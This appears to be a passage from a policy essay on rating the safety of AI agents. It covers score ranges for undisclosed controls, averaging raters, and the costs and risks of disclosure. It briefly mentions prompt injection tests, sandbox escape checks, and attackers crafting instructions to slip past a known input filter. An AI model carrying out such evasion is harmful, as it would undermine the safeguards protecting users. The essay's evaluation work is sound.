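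Raters should save their scores on a fixed date and compare them with later incidents, as Marsh McLennan did with Bitsight's ratings. The EU doesn't require ESG raters to publish this kind of comparison. For agents, this part of the design has the weakest evidence, because there are few products and many incidents stay hidden. Until better records exist, raters could check whether their scores predict the results of new attacks by an independent team.

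### Scoring missing information as a range

A rater that doesn't know how good a control is can give a range instead of guessing. Suppose an agent can get 0 to 3 points for each of five controls. Its developer has disclosed three of them, which earn 4 points in total. The two undisclosed controls could add 0 to 6 points, so the agent's score is between 4 and 10. If the pass mark is 7, the rater can't tell whether the agent passes.

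A rater who insisted on a single number would have to choose a rule, and the rule would decide the result.

| Rule for the two undisclosed controls | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for each | 4 | Fail |
| Average of the three known controls | 6.7 | Fail |
| Middle of the scale | 7 | Pass |
| Full marks | 10 | Pass |

More disclosure would narrow the range. If the developer showed that one of the missing controls should get 3 points, the range would be 7 to 10, and the agent would pass regardless of its score on the other control. If the disclosed control should get 0, the range would be 4 to 7, and the agent would pass only with all 3 points on the other control. A cautious buyer could require the bottom of the range to be at least 7, which would reward developers with good controls for publishing the evidence.

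The range includes every possible score but doesn't show which ones are likely. It is also valid only if the scores for the known controls are correct. If those scores come from a few tests, the rater should report a margin of error for them as well.

Today the ranges would often be too wide to help a buyer choose. If a rater gave 0 to 3 points for each of the eight safety fields in the AI Agent Index, the maximum score would be 24. The average agent has 4.5 blank fields, so its range would be 13.5 points wide. Manus, with seven blank fields, would have a range of 21 points. Most agents' ranges would overlap, so the buyer could not rank them. Raters could narrow the ranges by testing the products themselves, for instance by checking whether an agent can open a file outside its sandbox.

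### When averaging ratings helps

Averaging can cancel out some of the raters' errors. The six sustainability raters that Berg and colleagues studied had an average correlation of 0.54. If they all measured the same thing and their errors were independent, a standard formula would give the reliability of their average, where n is the number of raters and r is the correlation between them:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 6 × 0.54 / (1 + 5 × 0.54) ≈ 0.88

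About 88% of the variation in the average would then reflect real differences between companies, compared with 54% for a single rater. The first few raters help most, with two raising the share to 70% and three to 78%.

The formula overstates the reliability of the average if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose only 0.40 of the 0.54 reflects real differences between companies, and the other 0.14 comes from errors that all the raters share, perhaps because they trusted the same misleading reports. Only about 65% of the variation in the average would then be real, and that share could not rise above 74% even with an unlimited number of raters. Nobody could detect the problem from the ratings alone, because the correlation would still be 0.54 and the formula would still give 0.88.

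If the raters measure different things, the average of their ratings has no clear meaning. One rater might test whether an agent resists hidden instructions from outsiders, and another might test whether it refuses harmful requests from its own users.

| Agent | Resists hidden instructions | Refuses harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A company whose agent serves only trusted staff but reads a lot of outside email would probably prefer A, while one that offers its agent to the public might prefer B. The average doesn't show this difference because it is the same for both agents. If a third rater also tested hidden instructions and got the same results as the first, A's average would rise to 6.3 while B's stayed at 5, although neither agent had changed.

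Averaging raters' scores for the same attribute is therefore much better than averaging their totals. For example, it makes sense to combine results from AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, because both test compliance with harmful requests. A combined score from AgentHarm and R-Judge would be hard to interpret, because R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour.

### Costs of disclosure and common tests

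Testing costs weigh more heavily on small developers. If a full set of tests cost $20,000 every quarter, a company with annual sales of $1 million would spend 8% of its revenue on testing, while a company with sales of $1 billion would spend only 0.008%. Small developers might skip the tests and get wide ranges or poor evidence marks, so agent ratings could favor large companies, as some sustainability ratings do.

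Disclosure rules could limit the burden by asking every developer for a few basic facts, such as the agent's permissions and default settings, and requiring expensive tests only for agents that could do serious damage. Saeri and colleagues propose something similar for company reports, with a short list of risks for every company and further questions that depend on its industry and role in AI. Raters or large customers could also pay for the common tests.

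But cost can't explain most of the present gaps. The enterprise platforms had the highest share of blank safety entries in the AI Agent Index, and they include products from IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, which could easily afford to publish more.

Developers may have better reasons to protect security secrets. An attacker who knew the exact rules of an agent's input filter could write instructions that avoid them. It is much less risky to publish that the filter exists and that 12 of 500 test attacks got past it. Details of a flaw can wait until the developer has fixed it. Anthropic left out the affected organisations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

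For more sensitive evidence, a developer could show the details to an auditor and publish only the auditor's conclusion. US cybersecurity rules make a similar distinction. Listed companies have to describe publicly how they manage cybersecurity risk, while operators of critical infrastructure report incidents and vulnerabilities to regulators in confidence. Buyers would have to trust the auditor, so raters should mark such evidence as privately checked.

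Common tests could also reduce the variety of methods that the EU wants to protect. Raters that put most of their effort into one set of attacks might stop looking for others. A small common core would limit this risk, but fewer results would be comparable. There is little evidence yet on how large the core should be. RiskRubric's new version could provide some if the Cloud Security Alliance published each scanner's results for the same agents.

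More disclosure might also increase disagreement at first, as it seems to have done among some sustainability raters. It could still be worthwhile if it made developers improve their products. Downar and colleagues, cited by Saeri and colleagues, found that British companies that had to start reporting their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% compared with similar European companies. Agent developers might likewise fix a weakness before they had to publish it, though they would also be tempted to neglect anything the rules didn't cover.
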